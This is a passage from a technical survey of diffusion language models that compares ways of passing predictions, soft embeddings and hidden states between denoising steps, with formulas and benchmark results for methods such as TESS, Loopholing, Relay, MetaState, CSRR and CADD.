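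During generation, the network's prediction must be converted back to the ±K form before the next step. Han and colleagues describe three ways of doing this. If the prediction is 0.5 for "milk", 0.3 for "water" and 0.2 for "tea", the greedy method gives +K to "milk" alone. The sampling method draws one token, so "water" gets +K about 30% of the time. The multi-hot method gives +K to every token in the smallest set that covers, for example, 90% of the probability. In this case all three tokens get +K, and the information that "milk" was the most probable is not passed to the next step.

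Each step then adds fresh noise and keeps none of the old vector, so no running sum of old predictions builds up. The usual diffusion update, which keeps part of the old vector, produced no sensible text in Han and colleagues' first experiments. With the greedy method, the noisy vectors carry one token per position to the next step, much as they do in a clamped Diffusion-LM with fresh noise.

A practical benefit of passing a distribution over tokens is that other programs can read it. Steering Diffusion-LM requires classifiers trained on its noisy vectors, while SSD-LM can be steered with existing text classifiers, as long as they split text into the same tokens.

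### How TESS keeps the alternatives

SSD-LM writes blocks of 25 tokens, while TESS refines the whole output at once. TESS uses the greedy method, so "water" and "tea" can reach the next step only through self-conditioning. Instead of placing the old prediction beside the noisy vector, TESS averages two distributions:

p = ½ (softmax(s_t) + softmax(ŝ₀)),

where s_t holds the noisy logits and ŝ₀ the previous prediction. The alternatives survive only if ŝ₀ stands for the network's full output. The paper uses nearly the same symbol for the greedy ±K version, so the formula alone doesn't settle this.

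The network then receives the soft embedding of p. This keeps the input small but permanently mixes the network's last prediction with random noise. If "water" has a probability of 0.3 in p, the network can't recover how much of that came from each. Ordinary self-conditioning keeps the two separate.

Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues compared both versions on rewriting tasks. SARI scores the words that a simplification adds, deletes and keeps. Higher is better for both SARI and BLEU.

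| Task and score | No self-conditioning | Side by side | Averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplification, SARI | 44.1 | 52.2 | 54.2 |
| Simplification, BLEU | 30.8 | 43.3 | 40.8 |
| Paraphrasing, BLEU | 25.9 | 28.4 | 29.2 |

Most of the gain comes from feeding back a prediction at all. Averaging slightly improves two of these scores and worsens the third. *TESS 2* (2025), a larger general-purpose successor, keeps the logit vectors, the greedy projection and the averaging.

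### Three candidates in one vector

In all these models, the first layer receives a soft embedding, so what matters is how much of the distribution survives the averaging. The first section gave "milk" the embedding (1, 0) and "water" (0.8, 0.6). Let "tea" be (0, 1) and "juice" (0.5, 0.5). The probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 then give

0.5 × (1, 0) + 0.3 × (0.8, 0.6) + 0.2 × (0, 1) = (0.74, 0.38).

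A very different prediction gives the same vector.

| Token | Embedding | First prediction | Second prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| milk | (1, 0) | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| water | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| tea | (0, 1) | 0.2 | 0 |
| juice | (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0.4 |
| Soft embedding | | (0.74, 0.38) | (0.74, 0.38) |

The second prediction gives "juice" the highest probability and "tea" zero, but the next step can't recover these probabilities. Its input indicates only that the word lies somewhere in this region of the embedding space, which may be enough to infer that the cat drank something.

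In real models, the vocabulary is much larger than the embedding dimension. A distribution over LLaDA's vocabulary has about 126,000 free numbers, but its soft embedding, the probability-weighted average of the token embeddings, has 4,096. So there are about 122,000 independent ways to change the probabilities without changing the soft embedding.

The loss is usually smaller than this count suggests, because most predictions put nearly all their probability on a few tokens. Unless the embeddings line up in special ways, two different distributions over at most 2,048 tokens each will have different average embeddings in 4,096 dimensions, so a network could in principle recover a short list of candidates and their weights. In practice, words with similar embeddings will be hard to tell apart, because moving probability between them hardly changes the vector.

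### Softening the mask

A masked model can carry the same information if its blanks stop being identical. Three recent methods replace the embedding m of the mask symbol at each blank position with

(1 − α) m + α ẽ,

where ẽ is a soft embedding of the last prediction and α is a weight between 0 and 1. Tokens already on the canvas stay as they are.

Hersche, Moor-Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Soft-Masked Diffusion Language Models*, put only the top one or top three candidates into ẽ. The weight rises with the network's confidence, and three extra parameters, learned along with the network, set how steeply and how far it rises. Hersche and colleagues train the network with the two-run method of self-conditioning.

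*Latent Refinement Decoding* (2025) needs no training. Its average covers the most likely tokens up to a total probability of 90%, and its weight is

α = r (1 − H / ln V),

where H is the entropy of the prediction, V is the size of the vocabulary and r is 0.1 or 0.2. Entropy is zero when the network is certain and reaches ln V when all tokens are equally likely.

Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Context Diffusion Language Models*, average over the entire vocabulary and reverse the weighting, with α = H / ln V, so that more uncertain positions get more weight. They argue that these positions carry the most important information. In training, a second, frozen model supplies the predictions that go into the masked positions, so the main model learns to use carried distributions without training through a chain of denoising steps. The frozen model can be smaller than the main one,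 and a 1.7-billion-parameter model was used to train models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. When generating text, the main model feeds back its own predictions.

The two entropy formulas give almost the same weight for a typical short list of candidates, even though they look like opposites. The table uses LLaDA's vocabulary and r = 0.1.

| Prediction | α in *Latent Refinement Decoding* | α in Residual Context Diffusion |
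|---|---|---|
| One certain token | 0.10 | 0 |
| 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 1,000 equally likely tokens | 0.04 | 0.59 |

In the three-drinks example, both methods leave the blank about 91% mask. They differ mainly when the network's prediction is very uncertain. Hu and colleagues' method then passes on a heavily weighted average of very many words, which can convey a topic or a part of speech but hardly a particular candidate.

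### Results on benchmarks

The next table compares each method with ordinary masks on the same model. Where a method involves training, the model with ordinary masks was trained for the same number of updates (soft masks) or on the same number of tokens (Residual Context Diffusion). SDAR is a family of models that generate text block by block, and AIME is a difficult mathematics competition for school students.

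| Method | Model | Test | Ordinary masks (%) | Softened masks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft masks, a quarter of the steps | Dream-7B | HumanEval | 19.0 | 24.8 |
| Soft masks, all steps | Dream-7B | HumanEval | 59.5 | 57.8 |
| *Latent Refinement Decoding* | Dream-7B | HumanEval | 56.1 | 60.9 |
| *Latent Refinement Decoding* | Dream-7B | GSM8K | 80.2 | 82.7 |
| Residual Context Diffusion | LLaDA-8B | GSM8K | 75.7 | 78.1 |
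| Residual Context Diffusion | SDAR-8B | MATH500 | 64.2 | 74.4 |
| Residual Context Diffusion | SDAR-8B | AIME 2024 | 7.1 | 18.8 |

Hersche and colleagues found their largest gains when the model had few steps. On the programming test MBPP, Dream-7B improved from 27.0% to 32.3% with a quarter of the steps, but fell from 58.3% to 56.4% with the full number. A related model, Dream-Coder, still gained slightly even then. This pattern makes sense if the main benefit is helping the model choose words that fit together. With few steps, it has to write several words at once, so it helps to have information about what the other blanks are likely to become. With one word per step, the model can get most of the context it needs from the words already on the canvas.

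The method also helped a small model of 169 million parameters write web text. When the model was trained from scratch, soft masks raised its Mauve score from 3.4 to 59.6 out of 100 with the same number of network runs. Continuing to train a finished model with soft masks lowered its perplexity from 23.1 to 21.6, while continuing with ordinary masks lowered it only to 22.9. The perplexity comparison somewhat favors soft masks, since scoring a text with them takes two runs of the network instead of one.

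Hu and colleagues report the largest gains in reasoning. To test whether more training would do as well, they trained the SDAR model with ordinary masks for three more passes through the data. It reached 68.0% on MATH500 and 9.0% on AIME 2024, still far below the model with softened masks. But their method also needs the reference model, and it increases training computation by up to 50%.

*Latent Refinement Decoding* reports speed-ups of up to 10.6 times, but these come mostly from stopping early, when the predictions no longer change and much of a long canvas is padding. Without early stopping, the model produced non-padding text only 1.06 to 1.09 times as fast.

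The same paper compares its frozen models with trained ones. On GSM8K, its frozen model scored 84.5%, against 79.1% for a released LLaDA model trained with Residual Context Diffusion. This is weak evidence about which feedback is better, because the ordinary LLaDA-Instruct already scored 81.3% without feedback.

DiffusionGemma already carries a soft embedding of its last prediction. A version of the method adapted to it added 0.7 to 1.5 points on four tests. The gains were 1.6 to 2.7 points on NVIDIA's Nemotron diffusion model, which had no soft feedback before. The difference is small, but its direction is what one would expect if the method's feedback and DiffusionGemma's own supply much the same information.

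### Whether the alternatives matter

The benefit of a softened mask could come from passing the second and third candidates to the next step, or just from passing the top one. Several results suggest it comes from the top one. Hersche and colleagues got their best coding scores when they mixed in only one candidate, so that each masked position passed on one token and one number for the network's confidence. But three candidates worked best overall in their tests.

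*Latent Refinement Decoding* found something similar without training. Lowering its cut-off from 90% to 20% of the probability left very few tokens in the average, often just one, but accuracy was still close to its best.

Hu and colleagues report the opposite. Accuracy fell severely when they fed back only the top token to models that had not been trained on softened masks. If this variant kept their entropy weighting, it also gave the top token the most influence where it was least reliable. In the same experiment, weighting by entropy worked better than weighting by confidence. But the confidence rules had no upper limit, so they replaced most of the mask at nearly every position, and *Latent Refinement Decoding* also collapses when its limit r is raised to 1. Entropy weighting usually keeps the weight small, which may explain part of its advantage.

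The content of the vector matters. Replacing the soft embedding with random noise of similar size lowered Dream's GSM8K score from 80.2% to 70.4%.

*Latent Refinement Decoding* also includes a cleaner test of one step. It took canvases from ordinary runs of Dream that had gone wrong, kept every written token fixed, and ran the network once with plain blanks and once with softened ones. At positions where the plain prediction was wrong, the right token's average probability on GSM8K rose from 0.11 to 0.23 in problems that the full method later solved, and from 0.09 to 0.15 in problems it still got wrong. Only the carried vectors differed between the two runs, so they must have caused the change. But the test covers only the ordinary model's mistakes, so it doesn't measure how often the vectors make a right prediction wrong. The paper mentions such cases, including one in which a correct 68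 became 88.

### A readable list with room for other things

A developer can print the candidates at each blank and their probabilities. For these methods, the printout covers everything carried at that blank, because the program computes the carried vector from the distribution by a fixed formula. But a person will normally look at only the first few entries, and in Residual Context Diffusion the other 126,000 also affect the average.

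The length of the list therefore limits how much information a mask can pass on. At 16 bits per number, a 4,096-number vector takes 65,536 bits. Naming three tokens from LLaDA's vocabulary takes about 51 bits, and two ratios and a mixing weight add at most 48, so a top-three mask can pass on about 100 bits per blank. The results with short lists suggest that this limit would reduce accuracy only slightly. Researchers have tried shortening the list on DiffusionGemma, as a later section describes.

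A model could use even a short list of token probabilities as a code, like the 1% probability for "36" in the last section, but none of the three methods clearly teaches it to. *Latent Refinement Decoding* changes no weights, Residual Context Diffusion trains on another model's predictions, and soft masks rely on the stop-gradient, which keeps the learning signal from reaching the first run. Hersche and colleagues tried letting the signal through, which could have trained the first run to produce useful hints, but perplexity didn't improve. Their experiment used a small model predicting web text, with only two runs in the chain, so the result might not hold for long calculations.

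More computation on soft blanks doesn't automatically help either. *Latent Refinement Decoding* runs the network repeatedly before it writes anything, until the predictions settle or it reaches 20 steps. On HumanEval, predictions for 69% of the problems settled by the second step. Another variant made a fixed number of these runs before every token, and scored 60.4% on HumanEval with one run and 58.8% with five. A frozen model seems to use the soft blanks to make its predictions consistent with each other, and further runs soon add nothing.

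Softened masks also can't record which alternatives belong together, such as "she" with "sells" and "they" with "sell" in the last section's example, because they store a separate distribution for each position. Recording this directly would take a probability for every combination of tokens, or about 16 billion numbers for two positions with LLaDA's vocabulary.

Only blank positions carry a mixture, so the channel also narrows with each token written and carries nothing once the text is complete. Xia and colleagues contrast this approach with their own memory for LLaDA and Dream, which keeps its vectors in a separate store of fixed size and uses them to adjust the input embeddings at every position, written or blank.

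## Passing hidden states alongside the tokens

Softened masks carry only a summary of the likely words, and only at masked positions. The hidden state, the vector from which the model predicts those words, can hold more information, and a model can pass it on at every position. Several groups have added a latent pathway to masked diffusion, which carries such vectors from one denoising step to the next alongside the tokens. These methods include Loopholing (Jo and colleagues), MetaState (Xia and colleagues), Relay (Rozonoyer and colleagues), and Cross-Step Recurrent Refinement, or CSRR, which Zhong, Fang and colleagues (2026) added in *On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models*.

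### From the last layer back to the first

Loopholing is the simplest of these. Let x be the tokens and masks on the canvas, and h the last layer's hidden states from the previous step, one vector per position. A denoising step computes

h′ = f(Emb(x) + LN(h)),

where Emb looks up the token embeddings, f is the stack of transformer layers, and LN is layer normalization, which rescales each vector to a standard size. The output layer turns h′ into token probabilities, the sampler updates the canvas as in any masked model, and h′ goes on to the next step. At the first step, h is zero.

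Layer normalization ends with learned multipliers. In their web-text model, Jo and colleagues initialized these to zero, so training began with an ordinary masked model and gradually introduced the hidden states from the previous step.

Relay uses the same equation and differs only in how it trains the network. CSRR leaves the input embeddings alone. In the first layer, once the usual attention has produced its vectors A, a second attention operation reads M, the last hidden states of the previous step:

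A′ = A + α Attention(queries from A, keys and values from M).

The scale α is between 0.5 and 2. In Loopholing, each position receives its own old state, and in CSRR it can look up the old state of any position.

MetaState adds a separate memory to an existing model whose weights stay frozen. The memory has 64 slots of 1,024 numbers each. After every run of the network, the slots read the last hidden states through attention, which gives each slot a candidate value s̃. The slot then moves part of the way towards it:

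s′ = (1 − z) s + z s̃.

The network computes a separate z between 0 and 1 for every number in the memory. If z is 0.1, a number keeps 90% of its old value at each step and about 35% after ten steps. When z is 0, the number doesn't change. Before the next run, each position on the canvas attends to the slots, and the program adds the result to that position's input embedding.

The memory takes up about 1 million bits at 16 bits per number, regardless of the canvas length. LLaDA's hidden states for a 256-position canvas take up 16 times as much.

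| Method | What passes to the next step | Where it enters | Successive runs in training | Does the learning signal cross between runs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loopholing | Last hidden state at every position | Input embeddings | 2, on the same canvas | No |
| Relay | Last hidden state at every position | Input embeddings | 2 at a time, on successive canvases | Yes |
| MetaState | 64 memory slots | Input embeddings | 4, after a start-up run | Yes |
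| CSRR | Last hidden state at every position | First layer, after its attention | 2, on successive canvases | No |

### Room for more than a list of words

LLaDA's output layer computes about 126,000 scores, each a weighted sum of the 4,096 numbers in a normalized hidden state. Unless the weight matrix is rank-deficient, two different normalized states always give different scores. In principle, then, the full list of probabilities contains all the information in the normalized state.

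However, the difference may lie entirely among very unlikely tokens. A sampled token or a soft embedding would lose almost all of it, but a carried hidden state preserves it in full.

Passing hidden states lets a model store intermediate results with less effect on its token predictions. In the earlier example of 3 × 12 − 7, a self-conditioned model had to take some probability away from the right answer, 29, to pass on the intermediate result, 36. A model that passes hidden states can learn to record 36 in a direction of the hidden state that barely changes the probability of any plausible token, which adds almost nothing to the training loss.

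### Learning to use a state and learning to write one

Loopholing takes its two-run training method and stop-gradient from self-conditioning, but the first run passes on its hidden states instead of its prediction. Jo and colleagues used this procedure for 90% of the training examples in their web-text models. CSRR also has a stop-gradient, but the program fills in a token between the two runs, and both runs count towards the loss.

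Rozonoyer and colleagues describe such models as learning to use a state, whereas Relay also learns to generate one. Relay's gradient keeps the term that a stop-gradient removes,

(∂L₂/∂h₁)(∂h₁/∂θ),

where L₂ is the second run's loss, h₁ the state it receives from the first, and θ the network's weights. If having 36 in h₁ helps the second run predict "29", this term adjusts the first run to store 36 more clearly. With a stop-gradient, the second run can learn to use 36 only if the first run happens to leave it there.

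Relay's training imitates generation. It starts from an all-masked canvas and uses the model's confidence to choose which positions to fill. It fills them with the correct tokens, because a plain masked model couldn't repair a wrong one later. After two runs, it updates the weights and continues from the same canvas and state.

The network is therefore trained on states that have passed through many steps, but the learning signal goes back only one step. If a step computes something that becomes useful five steps later, training doesn't directly reinforce that computation. In MetaState's training, the signal passes back through four steps.

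### Why the computation can grow with every step

A key-value cache adds no serial depth because each stored vector comes back at the layer that produced it. These pathways feed the last layer's output into the first layer. If the network has L layers, and D(k) is the length in layers of the longest chain after k steps, then

D(k) = D(k − 1) + L, so D(k) = kL.

In the earlier example of adding 64 numbers, h can carry the eight partial sums to the second step without any of them appearing on the canvas.

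CSRR's state enters partway through the first layer, so each step adds slightly less than a full pass to the chain of computation. Zhong and colleagues also tried taking the state from other layers and feeding it back in at other points. Most combinations beat the original model, and several beat the standard combination. The chain grows whenever the state comes from a deeper layer than the one it enters, so the choice of layers determines how much depth each step can add.

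The formula describes the longest chain that the connections allow. A trained network may use a much shorter chain, and may use the carried state only to avoid repeating work.

A model can also gain depth within a single step. *dLoop* (2026) repeats a group of layers several times before it writes any tokens, and each pass combines the previous pass's result with an encoding of the canvas. If only tokens carry over to the next step, the model still has to finish the longer calculation, or write its intermediate results to the canvas, before the current step ends.

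### Loopholing on web text

Jo and colleagues added Loopholing to a masked model, MDLM, and to a uniform-state model, UDLM. The table gives generative perplexity (lower is better).

| Denoising steps | MDLM | MDLM with Loopholing | UDLM | UDLM with Loopholing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 198.72 | 248.02 | 95.90 | 75.55 |
| 256 | 114.05 | 64.76 | 77.64 | 38.76 |
| 1,024 | 108.94 | 49.13 | 73.95 | 28.76 |
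| 2,048 | 107.20 | 44.51 | 75.45 | 25.06 |

The uniform-state version with Loopholing beat a left-to-right model, which scored 34.40. At 1,024 steps, Loopholing lowered the masked model's variety of words only from 5.64 to 5.55, still above the 5.44 of real text, so repetition doesn't explain the gain.

Beyond 256 steps, the ordinary models hardly improve, but the Loopholing models keep getting better. Part of the reason could be that h still changes during idle steps, which leave the canvas unchanged. That can't be the main reason, though, because with 256 steps the masked model had only about five idle steps on average, and Loopholing still cut its score by 43%.

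With 32 steps, Loopholing made the masked model worse. One reason may be the mismatch between training and generation that also hurts self-conditioned models when they take few steps. The mismatch can't be the whole explanation, because the uniform-state model improved even with 32 steps.

Two controls support the claim that the carried vector matters. Training the ordinary masked model for twice as many updates, to match the number of network runs, improved its score only from 108.94 to 108.22. In a shorter experiment, Jo and colleagues kept the two-run training but passed on a sampled token instead of the hidden state. The ordinary model scored 103.52, the version with the sampled token 93.71, and the version with the hidden state 55.04.

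Loopholing improved the prediction of real text much less. Its perplexity on web text was 21.90, compared with 23.05 for the ordinary model. (The paper's introduction gives the baseline as 23.82, but in its results table that is the score of the uniform-state model with Loopholing.) Doubling the ordinary model's training achieved almost half of this gain, lowering its perplexity to 22.54. Loopholing also runs the network twice on each canvas when it scores a text, so some of the remaining gain may come from the extra computation.

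The pathway barely helped a left-to-right model, whose generative perplexity fell from 34.40 to 34.21. Jo and colleagues suggest that such a model loses little when it samples, because it chooses only one token at a time. A masked model, by contrast, discards its predictions at many positions in every step.

### Number puzzles

Jo and colleagues also tested Loopholing on puzzles in which a model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The baseline is MGDM, a masked diffusion model designed for reasoning. The table shows the percentage of puzzles solved.

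| Puzzle | MGDM, 6M parameters | With Loopholing | MGDM, 85M parameters | With Loopholing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, four numbers | 45 | 56.3 | 86.5 | 94.4 |
| Game of 24 | 12 | 28 | 47 | 63 |
| Countdown, five numbers | 5.9 | 10.3 | 35.7 | 41.3 |

The models write out their intermediate results. To reach 29 from 24, 59, 23 and 77, for example, a solution states that 24 + 59 = 83, 77 − 23 = 54 and 83 − 54 = 29. A model could therefore solve more puzzles without doing any arithmetic that it doesn't write down. Jo and colleagues think the pathway helps the model keep several possible solutions open until it has to choose.

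The control with doubled training was run on web text but not on these puzzles. On the puzzles, both models trained for the same number of passes through the data, so the Loopholing model ran its network almost twice as often.

### Separating the causes on Sudoku

Rozonoyer and colleagues changed one part of the method at a time. They trained small networks, with four layers and about 7 million parameters, on hard Sudoku puzzles. Some networks used the same embedding table for input and output, and others had two separate tables.

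| Training method | Puzzles solved, shared table (%) | Puzzles solved, separate tables (%) | Network runs per puzzle, shared table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard random masking | 20.3 | 18.6 | 13.8 |
| Rollouts, no state passed | 38.7 | 35.6 | 12.5 |
| State passed, with stop-gradient | 58.4 | 59.5 | 7.6 |
| State passed and trained through two runs (Relay) | 62.7 | 62.1 | 7.4 |

Rollouts train the model on boards filled in the order it would choose. Standard training instead hides random cells, which produces many boards the model would rarely see when solving a puzzle. With the shared table, rollouts account for 18.4 of the 42.4 points gained, and passing the state accounts for another 19.7. Learning to write the state adds only 4.3 points, or 2.6 with separate tables. That gain is uncertain because results vary by up to about 3 points between training runs.

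The pathway also reduced the number of runs needed to solve a puzzle. With the pathway, four layers and about seven runs can form a chain of roughly 28 layers. The ordinary network has only four layers per run and can pass on an intermediate result only by writing it as a digit. This fits the idea that the network continues its calculations across steps, but the state could also help by keeping simultaneous choices consistent. On puzzles solvable without trial and error, Relay broke 15% fewer Sudoku rules than the stop-gradient version while filling more cells per run.

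In a separate comparison with one training run per design, adding the old hidden state directly to the input gave 65.1%, sending it through a small extra network gave 62.3%, and reading it through attention gave 46.9%. MetaState and CSRR both use attention and report gains, so this ranking may not hold for larger models.

### The same comparison on code

The results are less clear for a larger model. Rozonoyer and colleagues fine-tuned Fast-dLLM v2, a diffusion model with 1.5 billion parameters, for 200 updates on code and mathematics.

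| Training method | HumanEval (%) | Network runs | MBPP (%) | Network runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 38.4 | 178 | 46.8 | 133 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 38.4 | 131 | 43.9 | 85 |
| Rollouts, no state passed | 42.7 | 118 | 46.6 | 77 |
| State passed, with stop-gradient | 38.4 | 104 | 43.1 | 80 |
| Relay | 42.1 | 88 | 46.6 | 79 |

On HumanEval, rollouts without the pathway solved one more problem out of 164 than Relay did, but Relay was faster and needed 88 runs instead of 118. On MBPP, Relay was neither more accurate nor faster. On stricter versions of the two tests, rollouts alone scored 2.4 points higher on HumanEval, and Relay scored 1.6 points higher on MBPP.

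The model writes a token once its confidence passes a threshold, and all these results use the same threshold. With a lower threshold, the model without a pathway might also finish in 88 runs, perhaps with little loss. Rozonoyer and colleagues tried several thresholds on Sudoku, and Relay had the best combination of accuracy and speed.

Passing the state with a stop-gradient lowered accuracy on both coding tests compared with rollouts alone, even though the same change brought the largest gain on Sudoku. The drop may be partly because the pretrained network had only 200 updates to adapt to its new input. Learning to write the state seems to matter more here, though, because Relay recovered nearly all the lost accuracy with the same number of updates.

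### Whether longer training chains help

Removing the learning signal between steps also lowered MetaState's average score on instruction-tuned models from 53.6% to 52.1%. The same models scored 50.7% without memory, so about half of the gain from memory depended on learning to write to it.

Jo and colleagues found the opposite. They trained a finished Loopholing model for another 10,000 updates, letting the signal pass between successive runs. Generative perplexity rose from 49.13 to 83.08 with three runs and to 60.07 with four. They suggest that the model came to depend on particular patterns in states it had produced itself, but that doesn't explain why perplexity rose more with three runs than with four. The experiment also added only a short period of training to a model first trained another way, while Relay's Sudoku networks trained on rollouts from the start.

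Training through more steps has not brought clear gains either. On Sudoku, Relay solved 64.8% of a larger set of puzzles when trained through two runs, 64.4% with three and 63.6% with four, and one of the six attempts at four-run training failed. MetaState's average varied by less than a point between three, four and five steps. Sudoku may mostly need short-term memory, since each deduction soon becomes a digit on the board. A task that requires a model to keep an unwritten result for many steps would be a better test of training through more steps.

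### Pathways in 7- and 8-billion-parameter models

Xia and colleagues trained MetaState on 50,000 examples from a collection of instructions and answers. MetaState adds about 0.6% to the number of parameters. Across two mathematics and two coding tests, it raised the average accuracy of LLaDA and Dream by 4.5 percentage points, with average gains of 6.2 points for the base models and 2.9 for the instruction-tuned ones.

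To check whether the training data alone explains the gains, Xia and colleagues fine-tuned the instruction-tuned models on the same examples with LoRA, a method that trains small additions to a model's weights.

| Model and test | Original (%) | LoRA (%) | MetaState (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dream-Instruct, GSM8K | 74.8 | 76.0 | 78.1 |
| Dream-Instruct, HumanEval | 56.1 | 55.5 | 59.8 |
| LLaDA-Instruct, GSM8K | 78.5 | 79.2 | 79.5 |
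| LLaDA-Instruct, HumanEval | 37.2 | 39.0 | 39.6 |

MetaState is clearly ahead on Dream, but on LLaDA the difference is too small to mean much. The comparison also leaves out the base models, where the gains were largest. LLaDA-Base's score on GSM8K rose from 67.4% to 77.9%, but some of that gain could come from learning what a good answer looks like.

The gain on Dream also depends on the block size. MetaState raised Dream's GSM8K score from 52.0% to 74.8% with blocks of 128 tokens, but only from 78.2% to 78.9% with blocks of 16, where the original model does best. Using smaller blocks without the memory therefore achieves most of the gain that the memory provides at the standard size of 32. The memory could still help make larger blocks workable.

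Zhong and colleagues trained CSRR on 1,000 difficult questions with worked solutions. The full version trains the new attention module together with LoRA adapters on the original network, and a second version trains only the module. The researchers also fine-tuned a model without the pathway on the same data for the same number of updates. The table shows results for answers of up to 256 tokens and 256 network runs.

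| LLaDA-8B version and test | Original (%) | Fine-tuned, no pathway (%) | CSRR, new module only (%) | Full CSRR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, Countdown | 11.7 | 14.8 | 12.5 | 21.9 |
| Base, GSM8K | 64.8 | 71.3 | 70.1 | 79.2 |
| Base, SVAMP | 80.3 | 82.3 | 78.3 | 82.7 |
| Instruct, Countdown | 21.5 | 25.4 | 23.4 | 29.3 |
| Instruct, GSM8K | 78.6 | 83.2 | 80.1 | 83.5 |
| Instruct, SVAMP | 86.7 | 88.7 | 88.3 | 89.0 |

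On GSM8K, ordinary fine-tuning accounts for nearly all of the instruction-tuned model's improvement. CSRR beats ordinary fine-tuning by only 0.23 points, or three problems out of 1,319. On Countdown, CSRR's lead with the same model is 3.9 points, or about ten puzzles. The clearest evidence for the pathway comes from the base model, where CSRR leads by 7.9 points on GSM8K and 7.1 on Countdown.

Zhong and colleagues report the best of four values of α for each setting, which favors CSRR, but the effect in this table is small. Fixing α at 0.5 changes only the last result, which drops from 89.0% to 88.7%, the same score as fine-tuning without the pathway.

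Training only the new module shows that a frozen network can benefit from its earlier hidden states on some tests. Accuracy fell on others, such as SVAMP with the base model.

Neither LoRA nor ordinary fine-tuning trains the model on successive canvases. That training added 18 points on Sudoku without any pathway for hidden states. A cleaner control would train a model on the same rollouts as MetaState or CSRR but pass only tokens between steps.

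### Costs and limits

The pathways add fairly little to generation time. Loopholing adds almost nothing, CSRR adds about 4% and MetaState about 15% per answer. MetaState's extra memory use is below 1%. Rozonoyer and colleagues report that Relay reduces latency by 32% compared with ordinary fine-tuning, but they measure latency by the number of network runs, so the figure excludes the small overhead of reading and writing the state.

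Training requires more resources. Loopholing takes about 30% longer to train than a standard masked model. MetaState needs five successive network runs for each training example and must keep their intermediate results in memory. Relay's two runs hardly changed peak memory on Fast-dLLM v2, but only because that model's ordinary training already processes twice as many examples at once.

The pathway can be added to a masked model that has already been trained. When Jo and colleagues added Loopholing to such a model and trained it further, its generative perplexity fell from 108.94 to 78.31 after 10,000 updates and to 51.51 after 200,000, close to the 49.13 of a model trained with the pathway from the start.

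Jo and colleagues' largest model had 424 million parameters, and its advantage was about as large as their smaller model's. The largest models in the other studies have 8 billion parameters. DiffusionGemma is three times that size, but it passes a soft embedding of its prediction instead of the full hidden state. *Loopholing All the Way* (2026) continues this line of research with a language model based on pure self-conditioning, according to the paper's title.

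Jo and colleagues acknowledge that Loopholing still lacks a rigorous mathematical basis. In an ordinary masked model, the perplexity score is an upper bound for the same step-by-step process that generates the text. Loopholing's scoring procedure computes a fresh state from each masked text, but during generation the state depends on all the earlier canvases. The published perplexity therefore doesn't strictly bound the perplexity of the model that generates the text. A matching bound would have to average over whole sequences of canvases and carry the state through each one.

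## Running a continuous diffusion beside the masked one

Training a continuous diffusion beside the masked one takes only one run per example, while passing on hidden states takes at least two. One run is enough because the carried vectors have their own forward process, so the training program can make them directly from a real text. Ollu and Komodakis group CADD, CANDI and CCDD together as designs of this kind.

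### CADD: a noisy hint at every blank

Continuously Augmented Discrete Diffusion (CADD), by Zheng and colleagues at Apple, masks each token with probability t. Visible tokens keep their clean embeddings. For each masked token, CADD mixes the embedding e with noise ε using the formula from the first section, z_t = (1 − t)e + tε. The amount of noise depends on t, not on how long the token has been masked, so a token first masked at t = 0.9 loses most of its signal at once.

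At each blank, the network receives the mask embedding plus z_t and predicts only token probabilities. Training uses the ordinary token loss. The exact objective also contains a squared error for the vectors, but Zheng and colleagues usually leave it out to save computation.

In a step from t to s, each blank becomes a token with the same probability as in masked diffusion. If it stays blank, its new vector combines the old vector, the predicted embedding ê and fresh noise. With the schedule above, the step from 2/3 to 1/3 is

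z_{1/3} = 0.125 z_{2/3} + 0.625 ê + 0.32 ε.

The prediction ê can be a soft embedding or the embedding of the most likely token. The main experiments use the most likely token, so each prediction adds one token per blank to the carried vector, as clamping does in embedding diffusion.

During generation the missing words are unknown, so the first vectors are pure noise. They can still help the model choose words that fit together. In the earlier example of "she sells" and "they sell", the network can use the noise across the whole canvas to choose between the two, and then favor "she" and "sells" together before the sampler writes either word. With only plain blanks, the network has no basis for a joint choice. Shariatian, Simsekli and colleagues point out in *Latent-Augmented Discrete Diffusion Models* (2025) that a larger masked network doesn't solve this, because in a single step from an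 all-masked canvas it still samples every position independently.

Zheng and colleagues compared CADD with the masked model MDLM on web text. Both had 168 million parameters and took half an hour to generate 5,000 texts on eight GPUs. CADD had better Mauve scores and generative perplexity at every step count tested from 128 to 4,096. Between 1,024 and 4,096 steps, its generative perplexity fell from 44.6 to 35.3, while MDLM's got slightly worse.

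They also trained a coding model in the same way as DiffuCoder, a masked model adapted from a left-to-right one. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

| Test | DiffuCoder | CADD, trained the same way | CADD, continued from DiffuCoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 67.1 | 72.0 | 73.8 |
| MBPP | 74.2 | 75.7 | 73.9 |
| BigCodeBench, full | 40.2 | 42.1 | 41.5 |
| BigCodeBench, hard | 12.8 | 17.6 | 15.5 |

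The middle column is the fairer comparison, because the model in the last column started from an already trained DiffuCoder. The gain on HumanEval is eight problems out of 164.

### CANDI: separating two kinds of damage

Pynadath, Shi and Zhang (2025), in *CANDI*, explain why Gaussian noise alone may suit text badly. They represent each token as a one-hot vector, with a 1 in its own place and 0 everywhere else. After adding noise with standard deviation σ, the average share of wrong entries that exceed the right one is

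r = Φ(−1/(σ√2)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This share doesn't depend on the size of the vocabulary, but the chance that at least one wrong entry comes out on top does. With 50,000 tokens and σ of about 0.24, the right token loses first place about half the time, although on average only about 75 wrong tokens exceed it. According to Pynadath and colleagues, denoising is therefore too easy to teach the network much while it can still identify the neighboring words. Once denoising becomes instructive, no identifiable neighbors are left.

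CANDI controls the two effects separately. Its forward process leaves each position clean with probability 1 − t and adds noise to the others, with σ set so that r rises linearly with t. The network also receives a learned signal that marks the noisy positions, and it trains on a weighted token loss.

In the reverse step, some noisy positions become tokens by the masked rule. The others move towards the prediction x̂:

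x_s = x_t + ½ (1 − σ_s²/σ_t²)(x̂ − x_t).

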